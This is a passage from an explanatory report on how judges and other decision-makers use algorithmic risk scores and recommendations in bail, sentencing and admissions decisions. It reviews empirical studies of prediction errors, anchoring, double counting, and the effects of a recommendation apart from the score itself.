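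Rambachan applied the test to 758,027 pretrial decisions in New York City and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes about misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The 20% is a share of judges, so the article misreads it when it says that algorithms would be 20% more accurate than judges. The figure is a minimum because the test catches only patterns that none of the permitted aims could explain, and a judge who passes may still predict badly. The article also reports Rambachan's caution that replacing judges with algorithms would not necessarily be better, depending on the criminal justice system's aims.

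### Twenty-one magistrates in Harris County

New York's data can show that judges depart from their usual patterns, but contain little about why. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) had access to magistrates' written reasons for *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, their study of hearings from 2020 to early 2025 in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston.

Under a 2019 court settlement, the county promptly releases most people arrested for misdemeanors without a bail hearing. A magistrate hears the more serious misdemeanor cases, such as domestic violence, repeat drunk driving and new offences by people already on pretrial release. After hearing from the prosecutor and a public defender, the magistrate either grants a "personal bond", which requires no payment in advance, or sets a money bail. The study covers 22,361 cases decided by 21 magistrates, who granted a personal bond in 17.5%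 of them.

The paper doesn't mention a risk score, but it says that Pretrial Services, the county agency that interviews people after arrest, sends the magistrate a report recommending whether to grant a personal bond. The researchers removed the cases in which a magistrate approved such a recommendation on paper without a hearing. In the remaining cases, some of what looks like a magistrate's own rule may still come from the agency's advice.

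For each magistrate, the researchers looked for decision trees that could reproduce the rulings. Each tree is a sequence of up to five yes-or-no questions about recorded facts such as age, pending cases and past bond revocations. There is rarely one clearly best tree, so the researchers collected all those that performed nearly as well as the best one, more than a thousand for some magistrates. They called a case unexplained if every one of these trees predicted the wrong ruling. The share of unexplained cases ranged from 2% to 33% across magistrates and was about 18% overall.

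The researchers then dropped the unexplained cases and fitted a new tree to the rest. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the new tree matched at least 85% of the rulings. The researchers base their claim that judges generally behave like algorithms on this result, but the figure is high partly because they had already removed the cases that simple trees couldn't predict. With all cases included, the best tree for each magistrate was between about 60% and 99% accurate. For one magistrate, Judge 4, accuracy rose from 66% to 92% when the unexplained cases were dropped. These results suggest that a few recorded facts account for most rulings by most magistrates, and that the magistrates differ a great deal in how predictable they are.

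The magistrates also follow different rules. Age was important in the models of all 21 magistrates and the number of past warrants in 19, but the other important facts varied. When the researchers applied the models for Judge 4 and Judge 9 to the same cases, they gave opposite answers for 94% of defendants aged 24 or younger. One of these magistrates may consider young defendants riskier than the other does, or may be more willing to jail them. The Harris County data can't show which explanation is right, and Rambachan has to settle the same ambiguity by assumption.

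Manchanda and colleagues measured consistency by matching a case with a similar one decided by the same magistrate and another decided by a different magistrate. Similar cases got the same result 76% of the time when one magistrate decided both, and about 55% of the time when two different magistrates did. Magistrates refuse most personal bonds, so they would often agree by chance. Two magistrates who each refused a random 82.5% of defendants would agree about 71% of the time, which makes 76% only modest consistency. The researchers describe 55% as close to random guessing, but it is well below this 71%. A figure that low could arise if some magistrates grant personal bonds far more often than others. The magistrates' caseloads also differed somewhat, so some of the disagreement may reflect differences between the cases.

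### What the unexplained cases contained

The researchers read the files of 100 unexplained cases and found an explanation for each. Some were data errors. In one case, somebody had ticked the boxes for both kinds of bond, and the database recorded the wrong one. In other cases, the defendant had charges outside Harris County that the dataset didn't include. The rest involved details that the magistrate knew but that weren't in the dataset.

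One defendant said he had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, and the magistrate granted him a personal bond. In two other cases, the database recorded the same charge, assault on a family member. One man had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, and the magistrate released him on a personal bond. The other had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their three-month-old child, and the magistrate did not grant him one.

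Manchanda and colleagues call all of this noise, because it interferes with their attempt to model the magistrates from court data. Kleinberg and colleagues use the word in a different sense, which covers none of it. A custody record from another county and the severity of a beating are private information that many people would want a magistrate to consider. Only the form errors are noise in the ordinary sense, and they don't show how the magistrate decided.

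The score of 100 out of 100 calls for some caution, because the researchers describe reading files only for cases that the trees had failed to predict. Most files probably contain some detail that isn't in the database, and a reader who already knows that a ruling was unusual will tend to find one that seems to explain it. Comparing these files with those from 100 ordinary cases would show whether such details are more common when a magistrate departs from the usual pattern.

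The study also has no data on who missed court or was arrested again, so it can't show whether the details predict misconduct. Its findings are compatible with those from New York. Magistrates may have a sensible reason for nearly every departure and still predict no better, because the reason has little to do with the defendant's future behaviour or because they give it too much weight. Some reasons may also concern public safety rather than flight. Harris County magistrates may set money bail for either purpose, and the man who beat his wife and child might have attended every hearing. Manchanda and colleagues suggest that researchers with good data on reoffending could extend the approach to check how accurate the magistrates' rules are.

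## How seeing a score changes a judgement

A judge who weighs the criminal record unevenly might do better with a risk score, or she might misuse the score too. Suppose she reads a file and puts the defendant's chance of misconduct at 20%. She then sees a score of 40% and revises her estimate to 35%. (A PSA report would show a number from 1 to 6, but percentages make the arithmetic easier.) Whether she was right to move that far depends on what her first estimate was based on and which facts the score already included.

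### The weight placed on advice

Researchers measure this movement as the share of the gap that a person closes:

weight on advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) ÷ (score − first estimate)

The judge moved her estimate 15 of the 20 points toward the score, so her weight on the score is 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the score, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it. A negative weight would mean she moved away from the score, and a weight above 1 would mean she went past it. For weights between 0 and 1, her revised estimate is a weighted average of the score and her first estimate, here three parts score to one part first estimate.

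The ratio becomes erratic when the gap is small. If her first estimate were 38%, a revised estimate of 42% would give a weight of 2, although she had barely changed her mind. Researchers often discard such cases, and how they calculate the weight affects the result. For example, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which 69 people made 32 forecasts each. In the rounds with a single adviser, the weight on a human expert's forecast was 0.55 when the researchers fitted one weight to all the rounds together, but 0.44 when they calculated a weight for each round, dropped the small gaps and capped the results between 0 and 1. With the pooled method, the weights on two kinds of AI adviser were 0.65 and 0.55. A difference of 0.1 between two papers may therefore reflect little more than how the weights were calculated.

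*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) found that people responded more to an algorithm's advice about risk when they received it less often, although the correlation was modest (−0.29 on one measure and −0.23 on another). A judge who gets a score with every file may therefore respond to it less than one who sees scores only occasionally.

### When movement is anchoring

Anchoring means that a number pulls someone's judgement further than the information in it warrants. A judge who raises her estimate of a defendant's risk from 20% to 35% after seeing a score of 40% isn't necessarily anchored. If she based her first estimate on a quick look at the same criminal record the formula uses, and the formula predicts risk from it more accurately than she does, she should have gone all the way to 40%. She shouldn't have moved at all if she knows that a clerk entered another man's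 convictions by mistake.

If people give an estimate before they see the score, researchers can measure how much each person changes it afterwards. Without that first estimate, researchers can only compare the average answers of people who saw the score with those of people who didn't. Asking for a first estimate doesn't show how much anyone should have changed their answer, however, and people may be reluctant to change a number they have already committed to.

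Randomly varying the score can show that it caused a change in judgement. If two groups of judges read the same file with different scores and reach different conclusions, the file can't be the cause of the difference. This doesn't prove anchoring, because when both scores come from good models, a judge who sees only one has a sound reason to respond to it, even though the defendant's outcome then depends partly on which score she happened to see.

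Deliberately wrong scores come closer to a test. Suppose a researcher raises a score from 20% to 60% and leaves the file unchanged. Anyone who checks the score against the file ought to give it less weight than a genuine one, and people who give it the same weight probably aren't checking. (Even they may be behaving sensibly if the researcher assured them that the score was accurate.)

Researchers can alter the scores they show volunteers in an experiment, but not the scores used in real decisions about people's liberty or education. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) say in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* that it would be ethically impermissible to knowingly show admissions officers less favourable scores for some applicants. They also cite a study in which child-protection hotline workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, a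 pattern that strong anchoring would not produce.

### Counting the record twice

Double counting is easiest to follow in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds by some factor, so a judge who uses the same piece twice multiplies by its factor twice.

Suppose the average defendant in a county has a 15% risk of misconduct, and one man scores 40% solely because of his criminal record. The record raises his odds of misconduct from 0.18 (15 ÷ 85) to 0.67 (40 ÷ 60), multiplying them by about 3.8. A judge who accepts the score and then counts the record again at full weight multiplies the odds by 3.8 a second time. If she counts it again at half weight on the log-odds scale, she multiplies them by the square root of 3.8, or about 1.9.

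| Estimate | Odds | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Average defendant | 0.18 | 15% |
| The man's score, which includes his record | 0.67 | 40% |
| Record added again at half weight | 1.30 | 56% |
| Record added again at full weight | 2.52 | 72% |

A judge who detains anyone whose estimated risk is above 50% would release this man based on his score alone, but detain him after either kind of double counting. However, 72% would be correct if she had learned something new that was as strong as the record and independent of it.

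The same mistake makes low-risk people seem safer than they are. If a man's clean record lowers his score from 15% to 5%, counting it again lowers his risk to about 1.5%. The mistake can also make people who pose the same risk seem different. Another man might have the same 40% score as the man with the long record, but because of his age and an open case. A judge who counts only past convictions again would leave him at 40% and put the man with the long record at 72%.

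A judge's information often partly overlaps with the score. An officer's note that a defendant is "well known to police" may mostly restate convictions that the score already counts, so a judge who treats the note as wholly new counts some of them twice. Radiologists made a similar error when they did not account for the correlation between their own information and an AI system's predictions, according to an abstract by Agarwal and three co-authors quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). They also gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own, so a person can both underuse a prediction and double count.

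Another problem with going over the record again is that people don't do it the same way each time. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* concludes that people make random errors when they work through data an algorithm already uses, and that these errors make their forecasts less accurate.

### Averaging at a fixed rate

People may also average their own view with the algorithm's, using roughly the same weights every time. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong call this naive advice weighting in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (2026). But the weights should change depending on whether the person knows something the algorithm doesn't.

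The judge in the earlier example estimates a 20% risk from the record, while the score is 40%. If she always splits the difference, she ends at 30%. But if the score is more accurate and her own reading adds nothing to it, she should accept 40%.

Now suppose she also learns that the man was carrying a bus ticket out of the state, and that this multiplies his odds of misconduct by six. Her own estimate rises from 20% to 60%. The score stays at 40% because the formula doesn't use the ticket, and she averages the two to get 50%. The best estimate would multiply the score's odds by six, which gives 80%. Averaging makes her estimate 10 percentage points too low when she has no private information and 30 points too low when she knows about the ticket.

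Balakrishnan and her co-authors looked for this habit in an online experiment where people predicted demand for 20 products with access to an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to average their own predictions with the algorithm's in this way, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, showing people which features the algorithm used reduced their error by 25%, so some of the error seems to have come from not knowing what the algorithm had already taken into account.

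Averaging a person's own estimate with the score always gives a result between the two, whereas double counting can give one beyond both. Suppose a judge would put a man's risk at 40% from his record, sees a score of 40%, and ends at 72%. Averaging can't produce that result. Her weight on advice can't be calculated either, because the formula divides by the difference between her first estimate and the score, which is zero.

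### Laypeople predicting misconduct

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested experimentally how people use a pretrial risk score. They started from US records of felony defendants arrested between 1990 and 2009 and kept 47,141 whom courts had released, so that they knew how each case turned out. About 30% had missed court or been arrested again. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on five facts: age, type of offence, past arrests, past convictions and past failures to appear. Its area under the curve was 0.67, similar to that of real pretrial tools.

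In June 2018, 554 people took part in an experiment through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read short profiles of 25 defendants and estimated the risk of misconduct in steps of 10 points. The control group saw only the profiles, while the treatment group also saw the model's prediction. Everyone could earn a bonus for accuracy.

| | People without the score | People with the score | Score alone |
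|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (1 minus squared error) | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| False positive rate, with a 50% cut-off | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

People predicted more accurately with the score than without it, but still less accurately than the score alone. The differences were small, and it is easy to do fairly well on this scale. If the profiles resembled the full set of released defendants, someone who answered 30% every time would have averaged about 0.79, roughly the same as the people who saw the score.

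Green and Chen estimated that participants gave the score an average weight of 0.61, taking the control group's average estimate for each defendant as the starting point. This isn't evidence of anchoring, because the score was more accurate than the participants, who on average would probably have done better by moving further towards it. Among the 156 people who described their strategy, the 10 who said they followed the score completely had the highest average accuracy and the 9 who said they ignored it had the lowest, although both groups are very small.

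Participants also had almost nothing to add to the score, because each profile contained only the five facts the model used, plus the defendant's race and gender. The experiment can therefore show how people reweigh recorded facts, but not how well they would use information from outside the profile, such as a bus ticket or a relative's offer to bring the defendant to court.

Participants matched the score in 41% of predictions, went above it in 27% and went below it in 32%. They were more likely to go above it for defendants who were younger, had a violent charge, had more arrests and convictions, or had missed court before. The model already included all of these facts, so Green and Chen describe the behaviour as essentially double counting.

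The pattern fits that description, but averaging could also produce it. If two defendants both have scores of 40%, a participant's own estimates might be 60% for the one with a long record and 20% for the other. With a weight of 0.61 on the score, she would end at about 48% and 32%. She would be above the score for the man with the long record because she kept some of her own higher estimate, without applying his record to the score a second time. Whether she averages or applies the record again, she is adjusting the score for a fact it includes, and a researcher would need her first estimate to tell which she did.

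Participants went above the score in 30% of predictions about black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants. Green and Chen found no significant link between race and these departures once they accounted for the defendant's other characteristics. Black defendants in the data had longer records on average, so participants who counted the record again on top of the score raised their estimates more often for black defendants. But race did seem to directly affect how people responded to high scores. When the score was above the control group's estimate, participants gave it a weight of 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants.

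Participants also judged their own performance poorly, and the more confident they were, the worse they tended to do. Their ratings of the score's accuracy were not significantly related to its actual accuracy on the cases they saw, but they could tell roughly how much it had influenced them.

### Recording a first estimate

Green and Chen ran a follow-up experiment in March 2019, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. They recruited 1,156 people for the pretrial task, gave each person 40 profiles, and assigned each to one of six versions of the task. In one version, people made a prediction from the profile, then saw the score and predicted again. This version produced the most accurate predictions, both for defendants and in a parallel task about loans.

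That result suggests that making a first estimate does more than make people stubborn. It might help because people read the profile properly before they see the score. But someone using the score well would rely on it more when it was more accurate, and participants didn't do this in any of the versions.

Another version listed the facts that had raised or lowered each score, partly to discourage double counting. Racial bias in how people used the score persisted in every version. Besides changing their estimates of risk, people who saw risk scores became more risk averse in their decisions, according to *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, the abstract of a talk at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, about the researchers' experiments.

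### Admissions officers and two equally good scores

Lee and colleagues tested experts making real admissions decisions at a highly selective US university in the 2021–22 cycle. They built two models that predicted whether the university would admit an applicant. Both used the same method and kinds of information, but one was trained on a single past year of applications and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave 73% of applicants different scores on a scale of 1 to 10.

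For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers chose at random which model's score the admissions officers would see. The officers didn't know which model it came from. Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.4% when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference was 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so it could easily be chance. If officers were following the score, the difference should have grown steadily as the gap between the two scores widened, but it didn't.

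The university admitted high-scoring applicants more often, but it would have done so even if no officer had seen a score, because the models were trained on its past admissions decisions. Without the experiment, someone might have concluded from this pattern that the scores were influencing decisions.

Lee and colleagues conclude there is little evidence that the choice of score swayed the officers. Their estimate rules out an effect much larger than one percentage point. But one point is about a quarter of a 4% chance of admission, so the choice of score could still have made a difference that an applicant would care about.

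The experiment also measured final decisions, whereas the laboratory studies measured estimates. A score could change an officer's impression of many applicants without turning many rejections into admissions, especially since the models disagreed most about applicants in the middle of the range, who rarely got in. Similarly, a judge who raises her estimate of a defendant's risk from 20% to 35% will still release him if she detains only people above 50%.

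Lee and colleagues note that their result could mean officers gave the score little weight, or that they used it but treated a difference of a point or two as unimportant. The researchers do think it is evidence against the kind of strong anchoring that laboratory participants have shown under time pressure.

The officers had good reasons not to rely on the score. They had recommendation letters that the models lacked, and the university presented the score as a rough guide to where to focus, without suggesting a decision. The score also predicted the university's own decisions, which experienced officers could predict themselves. A judge may be much less able to predict what a defendant will do, which is what a pretrial score estimates.

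### How far laypeople can stand in for judges

Green and Chen caution that their participants were laypeople and that judges may behave differently. The median participant in their first experiment spent 12 minutes on the task, and the bonus was at most 8 cents per prediction. Participants estimated risk but did not decide whether to detain anyone. Judges have legal duties, professional experience and people to answer to, any of which could make them rely on a score more or less.

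The experiments resemble some courtrooms more than others. Much like the participants, a Utah judge with a one-line affidavit and a PSA report has little information beyond the facts the formula counted, and the report lists those facts, so she can weigh them a second time. The Dane County judge who hears from a defence lawyer has more information to add, but an experiment that gives people no useful private information can't show how she would use it.

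Experience may not remove these errors. The radiologists were experts and still failed to allow for the overlap between their own information and the AI's. In one version of Green and Chen's second experiment, participants saw the score and learned the true outcome after every prediction, but they did no better than people who never saw a score. Forty cases may be too few to learn from. A judge with thousands of cases has more practice, but she learns outcomes more slowly, often doesn't find out whether she was right, and never does for the people she detains.

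The laboratory results are therefore better evidence that people can make these mistakes than of how often judges make them. The weight of 0.61 is not a reliable estimate for a courtroom, because the participants had almost no private information and were less accurate than the score they were using.

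## Why judges follow or reject a score for reasons other than prediction

A judge can change her decision without changing her estimate of the risk. Suppose she puts a defendant's chance of misconduct at 25% and would normally set cash bail. If a tool recommends release, she may release him because she can point to the recommendation if he is arrested again. She may also accept more risk from some defendants than from others, for example from young people if she thinks jail does them more damage. Experiments in which people only estimate risk can't detect either reason.

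### Mistakes that people can see

Selective labels affect judges' incentives as well as researchers' data. If a released defendant commits a crime, anyone can find out which judge released him, but a needless detention stays hidden. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes the case of Keith White, whom police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which White couldn't pay, so he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. McKay suggests that decision-makers may be harsher than they should be because mistaken releases are more visible than mistaken detentions.

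A recommendation to release could reduce the imbalance by shifting some of the blame away from the judge. Suppose she regards misconduct by a released defendant as four times as bad as a needless detention. She should then release people with a risk of up to 20%, because at that point a 20% chance of the worse mistake balances an 80% chance of the lesser one. If she expects a recommendation to halve her blame for misconduct, that mistake is only twice as bad for her, and she should release people with a risk of up to 33%. She would then release a defendant with a 25% risk whom she would otherwise have detained, even though she has learned nothing new about him.

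### A recommendation without a new prediction

Courts usually introduce a score and a recommendation together, so it is hard to know which one changed judges' decisions. Kentucky introduced them separately. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses this separation to study more than 130,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013.

The state's tool at the time, the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, was a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions, mostly about criminal history. The tool classed defendants with 0 to 5 points as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate, and 14 to 24 as high. A pretrial officer described each case to a judge by phone within 24 hours of booking. The officer could mention the risk level but didn't give the number of points, and the judge decided in a few minutes.

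On 8 June 2011 a state law, House Bill 463, began recommending release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for people at high risk and didn't change how officers calculated the score. A judge could override the recommendation just by giving the officer a reason, even one as brief as "flight risk".

The legislature recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk cases, which made up about 90% of the total, but judges had been granting it in only about a third of cases. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching existing practice would have covered only scores below 4, instead of all scores below 14.

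If a recommendation matters only because it tells judges about risk, the new law should have had no effect, since judges could already hear the risk levels. If a recommendation also reduces the consequences judges face for a lenient mistake, judges should have become more lenient towards people at low and moderate risk and treated people at high risk as before. Consistent with the second explanation, release without money bail among people at low and moderate risk rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, with no similar rise among people at high risk.

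### The effect at the cut-off

That comparison covers people with very different records, so Albright also compared defendants with nearly the same number of points on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. After the law took effect, those just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail.

The recommendation explains only part of this gap. Judges also heard "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other, and people just above the line were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points, so Albright attributes only the increase of 6.2 points since then to the recommendation. Judges granted release without money bail to 16% of people with a score of 14, so an increase of 6.2 points is about 40% of that rate.

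The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Some of the change might therefore come from judges who were hearing it for the first time. To find out how common this was, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same on both sides. Having the "low" label raised the chance of release without money bail by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If every judge who heard the label responded to it equally, judges must have been using it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 ÷ 9.9). After correcting for the other 20%, Albright puts the effect of the recommendation at between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of roughly 30–40% in marginal cases. (Earlier versions of the paper put the headline figure at 40% or 50%.)

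A simpler check supports the same conclusion. Some defendants faced only misdemeanor charges and had no risk factors, so a judge would have known they were low risk without the label. Their rate of release without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

The data cover less than three months before the law, so the estimate of the earlier gap at the cut-off is imprecise. House Bill 463 ran to about 150 pages and also changed other things, including which offences led to arrest. Albright dropped the offences for which police were now supposed to issue a citation, but she can't rule out every other effect of the bill. According to Albright's CV (2025), the paper was still unpublished in December 2025 and a journal had asked for revisions.

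Other studies that Albright cites find that recommendations affect decisions. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) used arithmetic mistakes in sentencing guidelines and found that recommendations that were too high or too low changed the sentences judges gave. Hausman (2024) found that release rates in US immigration detention fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its tool. The agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so that change could explain part of the drop.

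### Was it cover?

Albright thinks judges became more lenient because the recommendation protected their reputations. She told McKay that when a lenient decision goes wrong, people may now partly blame the legislature, which wrote the recommendation. Her paper gives anecdotes in support. After New York changed its bail laws, judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, people called for a district attorney's removal over the low bail set for a man who later committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

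The Kentucky data support the claim that the recommendation changed decisions much better than the claim that it did so by protecting judges from blame. A judge might have become more lenient because she thought she should respect the legislature's wishes, even if nobody would have blamed her for a release. She might also have found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing, although the reason could be very short.

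The judge may even have learned something about risk. The labels "low", "moderate" and "high" rank defendants but don't give the chance that any of them will miss court. A judge who assumed that "moderate" meant dangerous might infer from the recommendation that it didn't. This explanation is less plausible for people with no risk factors and a misdemeanor charge, whom judges presumably already considered safe.

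### Different effects for Black and white defendants

In an earlier version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) also found that the recommendation raised release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, Black and white defendants at low or moderate risk were about equally likely to be released without money bail. Afterwards, white defendants in that range were about 10 points more likely to be released this way, although both groups had the same recommendation. Overall, Black defendants were 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to be released without money bail. If judges had always followed the recommendation, there would still have been a 3.3-point gap, because Black defendants had higher scores on average.

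Most of the difference in effects comes from differences between judges. When Albright's analysis allowed each judge to respond differently to the law, the difference shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. In over half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, but in a handful more than 30% are. Judges with a larger share of Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, by about 4 points for every 10-point increase in that share.

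Albright suggests that these judges, who are elected, may have expected less political cover in more racially mixed places. But the relationship is no longer statistically significant once she accounts for whether a county is rural, so differences between cities and small towns may explain the pattern better. The April 2025 version of the paper leaves out the analysis by race. Whatever the cause, the pattern suggests that judges given the same recommendation may not make the same decision.

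### An effect that faded

Megan Stevenson had already studied House Bill 463 as a whole in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), without separating the recommendation from the duty to consider the score. Bail decisions changed sharply, but the release rate for people at low and moderate risk rose by only 4 percentage points, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

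Stevenson's result is compatible with Albright's much larger effect because Albright counts bail decisions that require no money, while Stevenson counts people released, some of whom would have paid their bail anyway.

Stevenson also found that the changes wore off as judges returned to their old habits. A simple version of the cover explanation doesn't predict this, since judges could still have pointed to the legislature's recommendation, which remained in force. Perhaps the cover became less convincing as people forgot about the reform, or after released defendants committed crimes that attracted attention. Or perhaps judges responded at first because the law was new and officials were promoting it. Albright's data end in mid-2013, when Kentucky replaced its checklist with the PSA, so her estimate covers roughly the first two years and isn't evidence of a permanent effect.

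### When departing carries its own cost

In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) use a mathematical model to study what happens when a judge faces bad consequences for being wrong after going against a recommendation. The judge has private information, such as a defendant's answers in court, and the algorithm has information from a large database of past cases. The algorithm recommends release or detention. The judge combines the recommendation with what she knows, estimates the risk correctly, and decides.

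A needless detention costs her c₁, and misconduct by someone she released costs her c₂. If the algorithm recommended release and she needlessly detained the defendant, she bears an extra cost of d₁. If the algorithm recommended detention and she released someone who then committed misconduct, she bears an extra cost of d₂. The highest risk at which she will release someone is

- c₁ ÷ (c₁ + c₂) if departing has no extra cost,
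- (c₁ + d₁) ÷ (c₁ + c₂ + d₁) if the recommendation is release,
- c₁ ÷ (c₁ + c₂ + d₂) if the recommendation is detention.

Suppose c₁ is 1 and c₂ is 4, as in the earlier example, and the extra losses d₁ and d₂ are also 1 and 4, so the total loss from each mistake doubles.

| Situation | Releases people with a risk of up to | Decision for someone at 15% | Decision for someone at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
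| No extra cost | 20% | Release | Detain |
| Release recommended | 33% | Release | Release |
| Detention recommended | 11% | Detain | Detain |

The risks in the table are her estimates after learning what she can from the recommendation, so learning doesn't explain the changes in her decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the extra penalty might come from audits or public backlash. It might also be psychological, because people tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and they may measure losses from the recommended action.

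The extra burden of departing from a recommendation can keep a judge from acting on her private information. Suppose the algorithm recommends detaining a man, and a relative then offers to drive him to court. The judge lowers her estimate of his risk to 15% and would release him if departing carried no extra burden. Because it does, she detains him, as she would have without the offer. Her decisions therefore show less private information than she has, so a court can't conclude from its judges' obedience that they know nothing useful.

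In the model, this makes decisions worse, because the judge interprets her information correctly and would have used it well. Real judges may not interpret or use their information as well. In New York, Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges' departures from their own usual patterns did more harm than good. A small disincentive to depart from the score might help judges like these if it discouraged them from acting on weak hunches but still let them act on strong evidence.

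The pressure to follow a recommendation can also be useful if the judge's cut-off was wrong to begin with. If she detains too many people because only mistaken releases are visible, a recommendation that makes release safer for her may bring her decisions closer to what the public would want. Albright makes a similar point about Kentucky, where the legislature and the judges seem to have disagreed about how often to require money bail. Whether the pressure distorts or corrects decisions therefore depends on whose view of how harmful each kind of mistake is turns out to be right.

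Albright's explanation also differs slightly from the model. She assumes that a recommendation to release a defendant reduces the cost of a lenient mistake (c₂), rather than raising the cost of a needless detention. A judge who detains a defendant against such a recommendation is unlikely to face blame, because nobody can show that the detention was needless. In the example, halving c₂ from 4 to 2 raises the cut-off to 33%, and so does doubling the cost of a needless detention, so data on decisions alone couldn't distinguish the two explanations.

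McLaughlin and Spiess consider several ways to reduce the distortion. If judges are reluctant to release people against a recommendation to detain, the algorithm should recommend detention less often. It could also make no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain, which would leave judges free to use their own information in borderline cases. Withholding some risk scores might also help, they argue, because a judge can treat a high score as a recommendation to detain. On this view, Kentucky may not have left judges entirely free when it made no recommendation for high-risk people, since judges were still told that the risk was high.

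### Rejecting advice to look independent

Concern about reputation can also lead people to ignore advice. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports a field experiment in which 450 freelance workers categorised images with the help of AI recommendations. A personnel specialist would evaluate their work, and the best performers could earn better-paid contracts. The researcher randomly varied whether the specialist could see how much each worker relied on the AI. When the specialist could see this, workers used the AI less because they feared that relying on it would signal a lack of confidence in their own judgement, and they performed worse as a result.

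*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) describes an online experiment in which people disregarded AI advice because of how others might see them, even when others' opinions of them had no financial consequences.

A judge may face both pressures. Voters might blame her for releasing a man against a recommendation, while lawyers and other judges might think less of her if she always agreed with a checklist. These experiments show that judges may override some scores for reasons unrelated to the case, but not which pressure is stronger in court, because the workers in them weren't making decisions about anyone's liberty.

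### Aims other than preventing crime

Judges have more reasons to depart from a score at sentencing than at bail. A bail judge in a place like the mid-Atlantic city is supposed to consider only the risk of misconduct. A sentencing judge also has to decide how much punishment a defendant deserves, and a fact that makes the defendant more likely to reoffend may also make him less to blame.

Youth is the clearest example. Young people reoffend more often than older people, so being young generally raises a risk score. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because they consider young people less responsible for what they do.

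Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied this conflict in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), using a risk score that Virginia introduced for sentencing. People convicted of certain nonviolent offences were recommended for an alternative to jail or prison if they scored below a cut-off. Sentences jumped at the cut-off, although people just above it were barely riskier than people just below it. As in Kentucky, judges were responding to the officials' cut-off as well as to the underlying risk. But judges in Virginia received the score and the recommendation together, so we can't tell from the jump how much of their response came from what they learned and how much from any protection against blame.

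Judges also departed from the recommendations systematically, especially by being lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending. These departures help to explain why Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable improvement in public safety or fall in incarceration after Virginia adopted the score. Age is one of the most useful predictors of reoffending, so a score can do much less to prevent crime if judges refuse to punish people for being young.

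Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had followed the recommendations strictly. Incarceration would have fallen, but young defendants would have borne a larger share of the burden. Whether that would have been an improvement depends on how much it matters to spare young people from prison, and we can't determine that by measuring predictive accuracy.

### An override that isn't a prediction error

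Suppose a judge has 50 prison places and must sentence 100 people aged 22 and 100 people aged 45. If they stay out of prison, 40% of the younger group and 20% of the older group will reoffend. A judge who cares only about preventing crime fills all 50 places from the younger group. Of the people she leaves free, 20 younger and 20 older ones reoffend, or 40 in total. A judge who thinks the young deserve mercy fills all 50 places from the older group, and 40 younger and 10 older people reoffend, or 50 in total.

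The second judge's decisions lead to 10 more people reoffending. A researcher who counted only reoffending would conclude that the judge predicts badly, but she might know the two rates exactly and accept the extra crime in order to be merciful. Stevenson and Doleac warned in an earlier version of their paper that such conflicts may have led other researchers to overestimate how often judges make prediction errors.

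Her overrides also add no information about risk, because the score already counts age. She uses age in the opposite direction from the score, so she isn't double counting it. A better algorithm wouldn't persuade her to change her sentences, since she doesn't dispute the prediction.

Some lenient overrides may come from mistaken beliefs about reoffending rather than considered moral choices. Another judge might fill the places the same way because she wrongly believes that young people usually grow out of crime before they can reoffend. If she learned the true rates, she might change her mind. The two judges' court records would be identical, and both might give "youth" as the reason.

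### Rich and poor defendants with the same score

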